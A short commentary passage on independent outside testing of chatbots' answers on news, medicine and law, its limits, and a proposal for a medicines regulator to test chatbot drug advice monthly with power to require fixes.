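People outside the companies do check ordinary answers. Full Fact and the European broadcasters have tested chatbots on news, and university researchers have tested them on medicine and law. They didn't need permission from developers, so developers couldn't redact their results. In this respect they are more like an expert community than the evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices are. But each project covers only a few topics for a short time, and companies have often replaced the tested models by the time the results appear. Developers don't have to respond, and no one is responsible for repeating the test on the next version.

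Most of this work would not require secret documents or access to unreleased models. For example, a medicines regulator could test every major chatbot's drug advice each month, using the versions patients use. It would need the authority to make developers fix the errors it found.
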